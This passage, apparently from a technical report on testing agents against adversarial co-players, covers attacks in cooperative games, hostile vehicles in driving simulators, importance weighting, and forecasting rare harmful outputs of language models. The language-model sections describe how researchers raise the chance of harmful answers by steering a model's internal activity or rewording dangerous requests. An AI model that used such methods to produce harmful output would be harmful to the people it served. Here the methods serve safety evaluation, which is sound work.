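In Lauffer and colleagues' attack on the clockwise agent, a rational co-player cut the agent's score from 240 to 4.6 just by circling the other way. The kitchen therefore allows at least two incompatible ways of working, which complicates their conclusion that it allows very little real variety. The search for diversity may have missed them because its agents learned to cope with a partner going in either direction. If so, those agents are a poor test pool, because they would make room for a clockwise agent and hide its weakness.

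The coin game gave a clearer case of real variety. One rational agent learned to collect red coins and the other learned to collect green. When paired, each first picked up its own colour, then they collected a matching coin and earned part of the reward. The cross-play score fell, but neither sabotaged the other.

### What the table of victims and attacks shows

Lauffer and colleagues also trained the agents under test, which they call victims, in seven ways and attacked each in three ways, using a version of the coin game in which players can't see each other's position. The unrestricted attack minimizes the victim's score. One rational attack has the same aim but uses a manipulator. The other maximizes regret by looking for a rational co-player with which a third agent does well and the victim does badly.

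| How the victim learned | Score in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack on score | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity, rational | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Regret training, rational | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training, rational | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training, unrestricted | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
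| Adversarial training, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros under the unrestricted attack come from self-sabotage, as before. The last two victims score zero everywhere because sabotage during training kept them from learning to play.

The victims' scores differ widely under the rational attacks. The self-play agent has the joint best score in training but drops to 0.16 when the attack maximizes regret. The agent trained with rational regret scores only 0.05 lower in training and never falls below 0.84. An evaluator who looked only at training scores would therefore pass over the more robust agent.

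An agent that scores well under a constrained attack may be robust, or the attack may have missed the co-player that would have beaten it. The self-play row shows the second case. The attack on score left this agent at 0.96, although the attack on regret found a co-player that held it to 0.16. Both attacks search among rational co-players, and the attack on score looks for the lowest score possible, so it would have ended at 0.16 or below if its search had succeeded. Lauffer and colleagues say that this attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

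They also have not proved that the training leads to truly rational strategies. The calculation in step 3 is noisy and needs large batches of games. A search for diverse agents takes about three times as long with manipulators as without.

### Priors learned from human driving

Developers of automated vehicles have plenty of human behaviour to learn from, but popular traffic simulators mostly control the other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded trips (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). These vehicles don't reproduce how much drivers differ or how they react to each other. A newer approach trains a model on recorded traffic to predict what a human driver would do next. The model's predictions form a *prior*, the probability of each possible move before anyone interferes.

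A faithful prior rarely produces a crash, because crashes are rare in the recordings. To get a useful test, researchers let an adversary control one vehicle but limit how far it can depart from the prior. In *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the prior ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Twice a second, the adversary takes the 20 most likely and picks the one that brings its vehicle closest to the tested car. A second model estimates whether a perfect driver in the tested car could still avoid a collision, and the adversary rejects moves that would make a crash unavoidable unless it has no alternative.

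Cui and colleagues varied the number of moves the adversary could choose from, using scenes from a large collection of recordings by the self-driving company Waymo:

| Moves allowed | Collisions with a car that doesn't react | Scenarios solved by a planner that reacts | Distance from real speeds | Distance from real accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
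| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Going from 10 moves to 20 makes the traffic only slightly less realistic but almost quadruples the collisions, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 would miss most of them. Beyond 20, the collisions barely increase but the speeds quickly become less realistic, so Cui and colleagues chose 20.

The column for the reacting planner matters more for testing a driving system, because a car that replays a recorded path can't avoid anything. The share of scenarios that the planner didn't solve rises from 9.9% with 10 moves to 13.5% with 20 and 18.3% with 50. Some of these are presumably crashes that no driver could have avoided and others are real failures of the planner, but the solution rate doesn't distinguish between them. The rule against unavoidable crashes greatly reduces the unsolved share, which was 47.3% with 20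 moves when the rule was removed.

A vehicle can also stay within a limit on each move and still follow a path that no human driver would take. A single move that is a tenth as likely as the model's first choice may be unremarkable, but ten such moves in a row, which take five seconds, are ten billion times less likely than ten first choices in a row.

Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, found a steadier trade-off. Their generator starts from a noisy plan for all the vehicles and refines it in several steps, guided by a model of normal traffic. To create dangerous scenes, they adjust the plan so that one vehicle pursues the tested car while the tested car tries to get away. They ran this at three strengths on 100 scenes:

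| Strength of pursuit | Collisions | Pursuer leaves the road | Distance from real motion | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

Every increase in pursuit strength brings more collisions and less realistic motion, so the evaluator has to decide how much realism to give up. A reader who sees a collision rate of 47.8% also needs to know the pursuit strength, because the same generator can give 18.9% on the same scenes at a different strength.

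### Is leaving the road implausible?

Both studies score realism by comparing the generated vehicles with recorded traffic that contains almost no crashes. But people brake and swerve unusually hard just before a crash, so a perfect copy of a real accident could get a poor realism score.

Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, tried to correct for this by training on real crashes. From about 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents, they kept 144 and extracted the paths of 385 road users. They labelled each road user's manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether the manoeuvres made the situation better or worse. They then took a model already trained on everyday driving and trained it on these crashes as well. To generate a test, the program takes 32 possible paths for the hostile vehicle, keeps the 6 that come closest to the tested car and selects the one most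 similar to known unsafe behaviour.

An earlier realism score penalized hostile vehicles for leaving the road. Stoler and colleagues dropped this penalty, explaining that vehicles often leave the road in real crashes, so doing so is not necessarily implausible in a dangerous situation.

They added their method to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and tested a range of driving agents:

| Generator | Tested agents' success | Distance from real accelerations |
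|---|---|---|
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 |
| CAT with crash data | 39.2% | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 |
| SEAL with crash data | 39.1% | 0.117 |

With the crash data, the scenes became somewhat more realistic and the agents failed less often. The lost failures may have been implausible ones, but the figures can't confirm this because the agents were weak drivers, succeeding in only 55.5% of normal scenes without any hostile vehicle. The training results are better evidence. Agents that practised in the crash-based scenes succeeded more often across seven kinds of test, at 40.4% against 36.8% with CAT and 42.8% against 39.8% with SEAL.

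A year later, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, by contrast counted leaving the road as a sign of implausibility. Their generator, COSTER, works backwards from a collision. It picks a moment when the model of normal traffic predicts a wide range of speeds around the target car, then places a new vehicle against that car, with a position, heading and speed that would be normal there. A second model reconstructs how the vehicle could have reached that point.

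| Generator | Collisions | Hostile vehicle leaves the road | Distance from real speeds | Distance from real accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 53.2% | 12.3% | 0.278 | 0.237 |
| SEAL | 60.8% | 19.1% | 0.283 | 0.242 |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 62.3% | 0.239 | 0.302 |
| COSTER | 100% | 10.2% | 0.249 | 0.098 |

Adv-BMT also works backwards from a collision but places the new vehicle at random. It is by far the worst of the four at staying on the road and the best at matching real speeds, so its plausibility depends heavily on which measure an evaluator trusts. Both generators start from a crash and so always produce one, which means the 100% figures don't show that every driver would have failed.

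A penalty for leaving the road excludes a car that crosses a field to reach its target, but it also excludes a driver who swerves onto the verge to avoid a collision, which is normal behavior. Without the penalty, both can stay. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to look at why the vehicle left the road, which none of these scores measure.

Even the two generators that learn from crashes or start with them leave out real dangers. Stoler and colleagues discarded videos of unavoidable collisions. Kim and Choi note that COSTER covers only collisions between vehicles and may overlook hazards in traffic where everyone drives at a similar speed. A driver who falls asleep on a quiet motorway would be one example.

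### Which sellers would go missing?

The table shows which of the four difficult sellers from the purchasing example each constraint would remove, as a test outside games and driving. In the last column, the generator allows only moves that are likely under a model of past deals.

| Seller | Capped preferences | Model trained on honest deals | Rational co-players | Likely moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
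| Confused person | Missing, because a slip is not a preference | Present if the records include slips | Missing | Present if the slip is common |
| Buggy bot | Missing, unless the designer lists the cancelling of large orders | Missing, unless the records include the fault | Allowed | Missing, unless sellers often cancel |
| Spiteful rival | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Hijacked agent | Missing, unless the designer lists diverted payments | Missing | Allowed | Missing, unless payment details often change |

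The definition of rationality doesn't exclude the hijacked seller, but Lauffer and colleagues' method would be unlikely to produce one. A manipulator that places only small orders gives the seller no reason to learn how to handle large ones. The extra training with the tested agent would then teach the seller to handle large orders honestly, since diverting the payment earns it nothing. Lauffer and colleagues added this training to prevent failures caused by unfamiliar situations, and a hidden attack that waits for an unusual order depends on such a situation.

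All four constraints exclude the spiteful rival, so combining them would only shrink the pool further. A better remedy, as with the crash videos, is to use records of rare, harmful cases as the standard of realism for hostile co-players. A company could collect past frauds and sabotage by competitors, generate sellers that resemble them, and report the results separately from those for ordinary sellers. Its pool would then include the kinds of attack that someone has already noticed and recorded.

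## How are test results reweighted toward the expected co-players?

A pool meant to expose weaknesses needs far more fraudsters than the company will meet in a thousand ordinary deals, or too few will turn up for the evaluator to learn anything about them. With *importance weighting*, the evaluator can test with any useful mix of co-players and correct the failure rate afterwards. The method takes the deployment frequencies as given.

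### Why the weights give the right answer

Suppose co-players of kind *i* make up a share *p*ᵢ of deployment and a share *q*ᵢ of the test. Their importance weight is then *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. The evaluator scores each trial 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplies the score by the co-player's weight, and averages the results over all trials.

If the tested agent fails at rate *f*ᵢ with kind *i*, a trial with that kind contributes (*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) × *f*ᵢ on average, and such trials make up a share *q*ᵢ of the test. The expected result is therefore

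*q*₁(*p*₁/*q*₁)*f*₁ + … + *q*ₙ(*p*ₙ/*q*ₙ)*f*ₙ = *p*₁*f*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ.

The test frequencies cancel, leaving the failure rate in deployment. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that a single test's estimate may be too high or too low, but the average over many repetitions is correct.

The cancellation works only if *q*ᵢ is above zero for every kind of co-player that the agent will meet in deployment and can fail with. It also requires the generated members of each kind to behave like the real ones, because weighting can change how much hard bargainers count, for example, but not how realistic they are.

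### A thousand deals with four groups of sellers

In the purchasing example, each of the four groups made up a quarter of the pool. With 250 trials per group, the calculation looks like this:

| Sellers | Importance weight | Expected failures in 250 trials | Points that each failure adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Hard bargainers | 0.38 | 5 | 0.038 |
| Exploiters | 0.0196 | 100 | 0.00196 |
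| Self-ruining | 0.0004 | 200 | 0.00004 |

The weight of 3.6 is 90% divided by 25%, and the other weights are calculated the same way. The evaluator can expect about 305 failures in 1,000 trials, or 30.5%. After weighting, the expected failure rate is 0.48%, the same as the deployment figure given earlier.

A real test would rarely give exactly 0.48%, because that figure assumes a quarter of a failure with ordinary sellers, and a test can only record whole failures. In about 78% of such tests, the agent doesn't fail with any ordinary seller, and the estimate is about 0.39%. One failure raises it to 0.75%. Two raise it to 1.11%, and the company rejects the agent because the estimate is above its 1% limit.

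The agent had no failures in 250 trials with ordinary sellers, but its failure rate with them could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 250 trials without a failure. Since ordinary sellers make up 90% of deployment, they alone could add 1.1 points to the overall failure rate, more than twice the true total of 0.48%. So even with hundreds of recorded failures, the evaluator can't rule out a failure rate above the company's limit.

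### What the effective sample size measures

A common check on uneven weights is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 3,276, or about 305. (The match with the expected number of failures is a coincidence.) For estimating the average price paid, the 1,000 trials would be as informative as 305 deals drawn from deployment, if prices varied about equally within every group. The figure is far below 1,000 because three quarters of the trials went to groups that carry only a tenth of the total weight.

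The formula uses only the weights, not the results. This test estimates the failure rate much more precisely than 305 deals drawn at random from deployment would, because it has plenty of trials in the groups where the agent often fails. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 0.20 points, compared with 0.22 for a thousand such random deals. But the evaluator can't calculate the 0.20 without knowing the true failure rates. An evaluator who saw no failures with ordinary sellers, and assumed the agent never fails with them, would report a standard error of about 0.09 points, which is much too low.

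There is a better way to divide the trials. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that an estimate varies least when

share of the test ∝ deployment frequency × √(failure rate).

For the four groups, this rule gives 631 trials with ordinary sellers, 298 with hard bargainers, 69 with exploiters and 2 with self-ruining sellers. The standard error falls to 0.14 points, which would take about 2,000 trials to reach with equal groups. If the agent had no failures in the 631 trials with ordinary sellers, those sellers could add at most about 0.43 points.

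The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates in advance and has to estimate them roughly from a small pilot test. If the pilot finds no failures with ordinary sellers, entering a rate of zero would give them no further trials, even though they are the largest remaining source of uncertainty. Entering the highest rate consistent with the pilot results avoids this. Trials should go to groups that have both a large weight and a lot of remaining uncertainty. An evaluator may still want more than 69 trials with exploiters for the separate purpose of understanding how they beat the agent.

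### When the weights don't add up as planned

The evaluator may draw sellers at random instead of fixing the size of each group. Suppose 1,000 draws produce 270 ordinary sellers, 245 hard bargainers, 245 exploiters and 240 self-ruining sellers, and the agent fails with all of them. Its weighted average failure rate is then 107%, because ordinary sellers were drawn more often than expected and each counts 3.6 times.

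The *self-normalised* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trials:

estimate = (sum of weight × result) / (sum of the weights).

This gives the correct result, 100%. It also works when the evaluator knows only relative frequencies, for instance that hard bargainers are about 19 times as common as exploiters. But it introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the number of trials grows.

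### No weight can replace a missing co-player

As with the generator trained on honest deals, a pool without exploiters gives too low a failure rate, and weighting can't correct this because there are no results with exploiters to weight. The evaluator can't detect the missing group from the effective sample size, which measures only how even the weights are among the co-players tested. If the 1,000 trials are divided equally among the other three groups, the effective sample size rises from 305 to about 403.

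A co-player that appears very rarely in the test causes nearly as much trouble as one that never appears. If only one trial in 1,000 involves an exploiter, that trial has a weight of 4.9. The estimate will be about 0.78% if the agent fails that trial and 0.29% if it passes. Over many runs, the estimates average out to the right answer, but the evaluator runs the test only once and has a 60% chance of getting the low figure. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) warns that rare failures lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

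*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared methods that learn to steer a simulation toward failures and then correct for this with weights. One simulated system was a pendulum that a controller keeps upright and that can fall to either side. A standard approach, the cross-entropy method, learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten runs of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little that repeating the test would not have revealed the error. The paper's own method, which chooses each push according to the pendulum's current position and speed, found both kinds of fall, and its estimates were 4% too low.

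They saw a similar gap in a test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the co-player was an intruding aircraft. The standard method favoured intruders below the tested aircraft and had an average error of −18%. Their method covered intruders above and below evenly and had an average error of −5%.

### Hostile drivers on a simulated highway

In one of the fullest applications of importance weighting to co-players, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) estimated how often an automated car would crash on a highway. This would have taken millions of miles of ordinary simulated traffic, so they made the traffic more dangerous and weighted the results to recover the natural accident rate.

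They used recordings of highway driving in dry weather and daylight from two driving studies at the University of Michigan. These contained more than 186 million data points, including about 14,000 lane changes. From these, they calculated how often drivers choose each of 33 manoeuvres in a given situation. The manoeuvres are a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, and 31 levels of braking and acceleration. In the natural version of the simulation, every surrounding vehicle picks a manoeuvre once a second according to these frequencies.

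The hostile version adds three steps:

1. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, the program multiplies its natural frequency by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. Feng and colleagues call the product *criticality*. They treat the tested car's software as unknown, so the estimate relies on simple stand-in models of how it might react.
2. If any vehicle has a criticality above a threshold, the program selects the one with the highest total. All other vehicles continue to drive naturally.
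3. With probability *ε*, the selected vehicle still picks a manoeuvre according to the natural frequencies. Otherwise it picks according to criticality, so common and dangerous manoeuvres become the most likely.

The weight for that moment is the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre divided by its probability in the test. Suppose *ε* is 0.5 and only one manoeuvre is dangerous, a sudden cut-in that drivers make once in 10,000 such moments. The selected vehicle cuts in about half the time in the test, so the weight of a cut-in is about 0.0002. Every other manoeuvre is half as likely as in natural driving, so its weight is 2. The program multiplies the weights from all such moments in a drive and counts a crash at the end as that product.

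Step 3 also ensures overlap. Because the selected vehicle always has some chance of driving naturally, every manoeuvre with a natural frequency above zero can still occur in the test, and no single weight can exceed 1/*ε*.

The products could still become very uneven if the program changed many manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues show that the error of ordinary importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of choices altered. They therefore altered only about 1.5 to 1.7% of the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. They also made only one vehicle hostile at a time, and justify this with US crash records from 2018, in which 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles.

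They tested two driving systems, one that follows fixed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each test was a drive of 400 metres. They counted how many drives it took to estimate the accident rate to within about 30%:

| | Rule-based car | Trained car |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between accidents | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Drives needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
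| Drives needed with hostile vehicles | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

Human drivers in the United States average 479,000 miles between highway accidents, so in this simulation the first car was about as safe as a person and the second was safer. Without the weights, the test would have overstated the second car's natural crash rate by a factor of about 285,000, because the car crashed in 4.6% of the hostile drives, or about once every 5.4 miles.

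The speed-ups vary more than the table shows. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times with each of three values of *ε*, the average number of drives ranged from 114,000 to 185,000 for the rule-based car and from 2,270 to 9,400 for the trained one. The speed-up is very large in every case, but its size depends on the car and the settings.

The traffic is also limited to what the recordings contain. A manoeuvre that never occurs in them has a frequency of zero, and so a criticality of zero, however dangerous it would be. Wrong-way driving, for example, is not among the 33 manoeuvres. The accident rate therefore excludes exotic behaviour, but it applies only to dry highways by day without such behaviour.

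### Are hostile accidents the same kind of accident?

In comments that the journal published, one of the paper's reviewers questioned the value of a correct total, arguing that a statistically unbiased method could still produce different types of accident from those in natural traffic. The reviewer suggested comparing the sequences of events that led to accidents in the two simulations, and wanted evidence that the method finds the types of accident that happen in the real world.

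Feng and colleagues replied with an experiment and a mathematical argument. In the experiment, they used a US crash classification to sort the trained car's accidents into five types: the car hits a vehicle ahead, is hit from behind, sideswipes another vehicle while changing lanes, is sideswiped by a vehicle changing lanes, or collides with another vehicle while both are changing lanes. After weighting, the rate of each type matched its rate in natural traffic within the precision of the test.

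The weighted rate is provably unbiased (right on average) for any event the evaluator defines, whether that is "any accident" or "a sideswipe after two vehicles cut in". This holds as long as everything that can lead to the event in natural traffic can also happen in the test.

This answers the reviewer's worry about the weights. The five types are broad enough that two rear-end collisions can come about in very different ways. The mathematical argument also holds for narrower types, but an evaluator would need more drives to estimate the rate of each one.

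The experiment compared one simulation with another, so it shows that the weights undo the effect of the hostile driving. It doesn't show whether crashes in the natural simulation resemble real accidents, and Feng and colleagues acknowledged that all their experiments took place in simulation.

The distinction also matters for the purchasing agent. Weighting can restore the proper share of each kind of fraud in a pool, but it can't add kinds that are missing. If the generator's frauds all rely on fake invoices while real fraudsters hijack accounts, the weighted rate will be precise but won't reflect the fraud the agent will face.

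### Learning where to look from weaker agents

To oversample dangerous co-players, an evaluator first has to know which ones are dangerous, and a good agent fails too rarely to reveal them. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the many weaker versions an agent passes through during training, which fail more often. They recorded the situations in which these versions failed and trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then used the network to choose the situations in which to test the finished agent.

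They tested this on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. The starting conditions were the shape of the track and the humanoid's initial pose. Neither test involved co-players, but the weighting works the same way.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
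| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 runs. Random testing for the same number of runs would have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With the predictor, they could pick a version that was more than three times as reliable.

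The predictor helped much more with finding a failure (about 3,100 times fewer runs for the humanoid) than with estimating the failure rate (34 times fewer). Finding a failure takes only one bad situation, while estimating the rate requires a test that covers all of them in known proportions. Success at finding failures is therefore weak evidence that a method can estimate how common they are.

The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its weaker versions. If early purchasing agents fell for fake discounts and the final one falls only for hijacked accounts, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong sellers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure in some situations, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. To limit wasted effort, they suggest running random tests alongside and using those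 results if they turn up several failures. At worst, this requires twice as much testing as random testing alone.

An evaluator can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a best estimate. Arief and colleagues compared the two approaches. An upper limit offers some protection against error, so it suits deciding whether an agent is safe enough. It is much less useful for comparing two agents with similar failure rates, because the agent with the higher limit may just have a looser estimate.

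### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model answers so many queries that even tiny failure rates matter. If it answers a million a day and fails on one in a million, it will fail about once a day. The people who write those queries are its co-players, and an evaluator can test only a small sample of what they might ask.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from such samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one if repeated often enough, so they measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities make a forecast possible because two queries that both get a harmless answer can still differ a thousandfold in risk.

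They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest queries, the scores follow roughly a straight line:

log(share of queries above a given score) = *a* × score + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and convert the score back into a probability.

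In the main experiment, an AI model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest.

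Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that counted any answer with a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts use no importance weights because Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens if users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. They say they didn't simply search for the worst query because a search can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice" and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

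### Making the tested model worse on purpose

Estimating one query's elicitation probability can itself take thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance weights. They leave the user's query alone and alter the tested model, adding a signal to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. Each answer then gets the weight

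probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

To preserve overlap, evaluators can mix in some of the original model's behaviour or let that model write the later part of each answer. Mixing in the original behaviour has the same purpose as *ε* in the driving test.

They tested five fairly small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests. The weighted estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Repeated sampling made a large difference in these models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

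In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The model can therefore fail at very different rates for two users with the same aim, and an evaluator who groups users by aim and tests one wording per group may be wrong by a factor of about 200,000. Weighting by group won't correct this if the wordings in the test differ from those that people use.

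Longer answers make the weights unstable, because a model writes one word at a time and the ratios for each word multiply. If each of 200 words has a ratio of 1.05, the final weight is about 17,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) limit this by monitoring the effective sample size as they train the altered model toward the rare event. When the weights become too uneven, they hold the model closer to the original.

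They checked the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For one type of event, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training. Its precision was still modest. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They used small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, because checking accuracy takes a huge number of answers.

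*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over users' inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, and so estimates their probability as zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one, and periodically shift effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure. In February 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* described the field as "still in its infancy".

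Most of this work holds the user's side of the conversation fixed. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their method to longer conversations by adding a simulated user who replies to the model, but they haven't tested this extension. Its results would depend on how well the simulated user's replies match those of real people.

### A population with a few attackers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, come closest to a weighted mix of co-players for a language model. They imagine a large population of users in which a share *η* are attackers and the rest are harmless, and ask how likely a safety violation is at each turn of a conversation:

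overall rate = (1 − *η*) × rate with harmless users + *η* × rate with attackers.

The program estimates this rate in stages. It scores each conversation by how close it seems to a violation, keeps the closest tenth, generates more conversations like those and repeats. Five stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, because 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. This takes about 100,000 samples in total, whereas plain sampling would need around 10 million.

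For populations with at least one attacker per 1,000 users, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. The method also needs labelled examples from the population to correct its scores, and Wang and colleagues had to redo this correction when they switched to another style of attack.

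The answer can depend as strongly on *η* as the purchasing agent's failure rate does on the share of exploiters. Better sampling can give precise estimates of the model's failure rates with both kinds of user, but the share of attackers has to come from another source. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) states the same assumption explicitly for driving and robotics. It takes the distribution of operating conditions as known, so every failure counted lies inside that distribution by definition.

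## Where do estimates of the deployment population come from?

The deployment frequencies in the purchasing example are invented. A real company would have to estimate them, and could use records of past deals, models trained on such records, language models that play the other side, data on which AI models other companies use, or forecasts of which behaviour will spread. Any error in the estimated frequencies directly affects the calculated failure rate.

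### How far a wrong share moves the result

As the first section noted, the purchasing agent's failure rate rises from 0.48% to 2.3% if exploiters make up 5% of deployment instead of 0.49%, with the difference taken from ordinary sellers. The table adds the shares in between and the warier rival:

| Exploiters in deployment | Original agent | Warier rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49% | 0.48% | 1.24% |
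| 1% | 0.69% | 1.28% |
| 2% | 1.09% | 1.37% |
| 3% | 1.49% | 1.46% |
| 5% | 2.28% | 1.64% |

The test results are the same in every row, but each extra percentage point of exploiters adds about 0.4 points to the original agent's failure rate and only 0.09 points to the rival's. The original agent exceeds the company's 1% limit once exploiters reach about 1.8% of sellers, and the rival is the safer choice once they reach about 2.9%.

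The company should focus on estimating the shares of exploiters and hard bargainers, because doubling either share adds about 0.2 points to the original agent's rate. Doubling the share of self-ruining sellers from 0.01% to 0.02% adds less than 0.01 points.

### Records of past deals

Suppose the company finds five exploiters in its records of 1,000 deals. If these deals were a random sample of future ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of exploiters would be about 0.16% to 1.2%. The failure rate would then be between about 0.35% and 0.75%, which is below the limit. A fairly small log is therefore enough, as long as future deals resemble it and the company can recognise exploiters. But a successful exploiter may look like an ordinary seller with high prices. If half of the exploiters escaped notice, the best estimate of their share would double.

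Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how quickly a log can go out of date. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed it until 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 at launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. An evaluator who took frequencies from the first weeks would have described a population that was mostly no longer active. The count of registered accounts was even less useful. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had ever posted or commented.

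The estimate also depends on whether the evaluator counts agents or encounters. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed 447,043 comments and 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Four accounts, 0.007% of the agents, had written 32% of the comments, so an agent that read comments at random would have encountered one of them about a third of the time. The share of encounters is the relevant figure for deployment weights. It can also change suddenly. After the platform intervened, these accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5%.

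Li also tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. Moltbook agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person telling it to post would disrupt that pattern. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement, and the rest were unclear. When the site came back after a 44-hour shutdown that had logged every agent out, agents with irregular timing returned first, which is consistent with people operating them. This evidence is indirect, since an agent can post irregularly for other reasons, and Li found no significant link between timing and either post content or owner type.

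Frequencies borrowed from human communities can be wrong for agents. A common rule of thumb for online communities is that 90% of members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 39% of agents on Moltbook had posted at most once, 41% two to five times, 14% six to twenty times and 7% more than twenty times.

### Models trained on records of people

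A company with too few records of some situations can train a model on the records it has and use the model to simulate those situations, as researchers have done with human driving. But the model will leave out any kind of co-player that is missing from the records. For example, a model trained only on honest deals will leave out exploiters.

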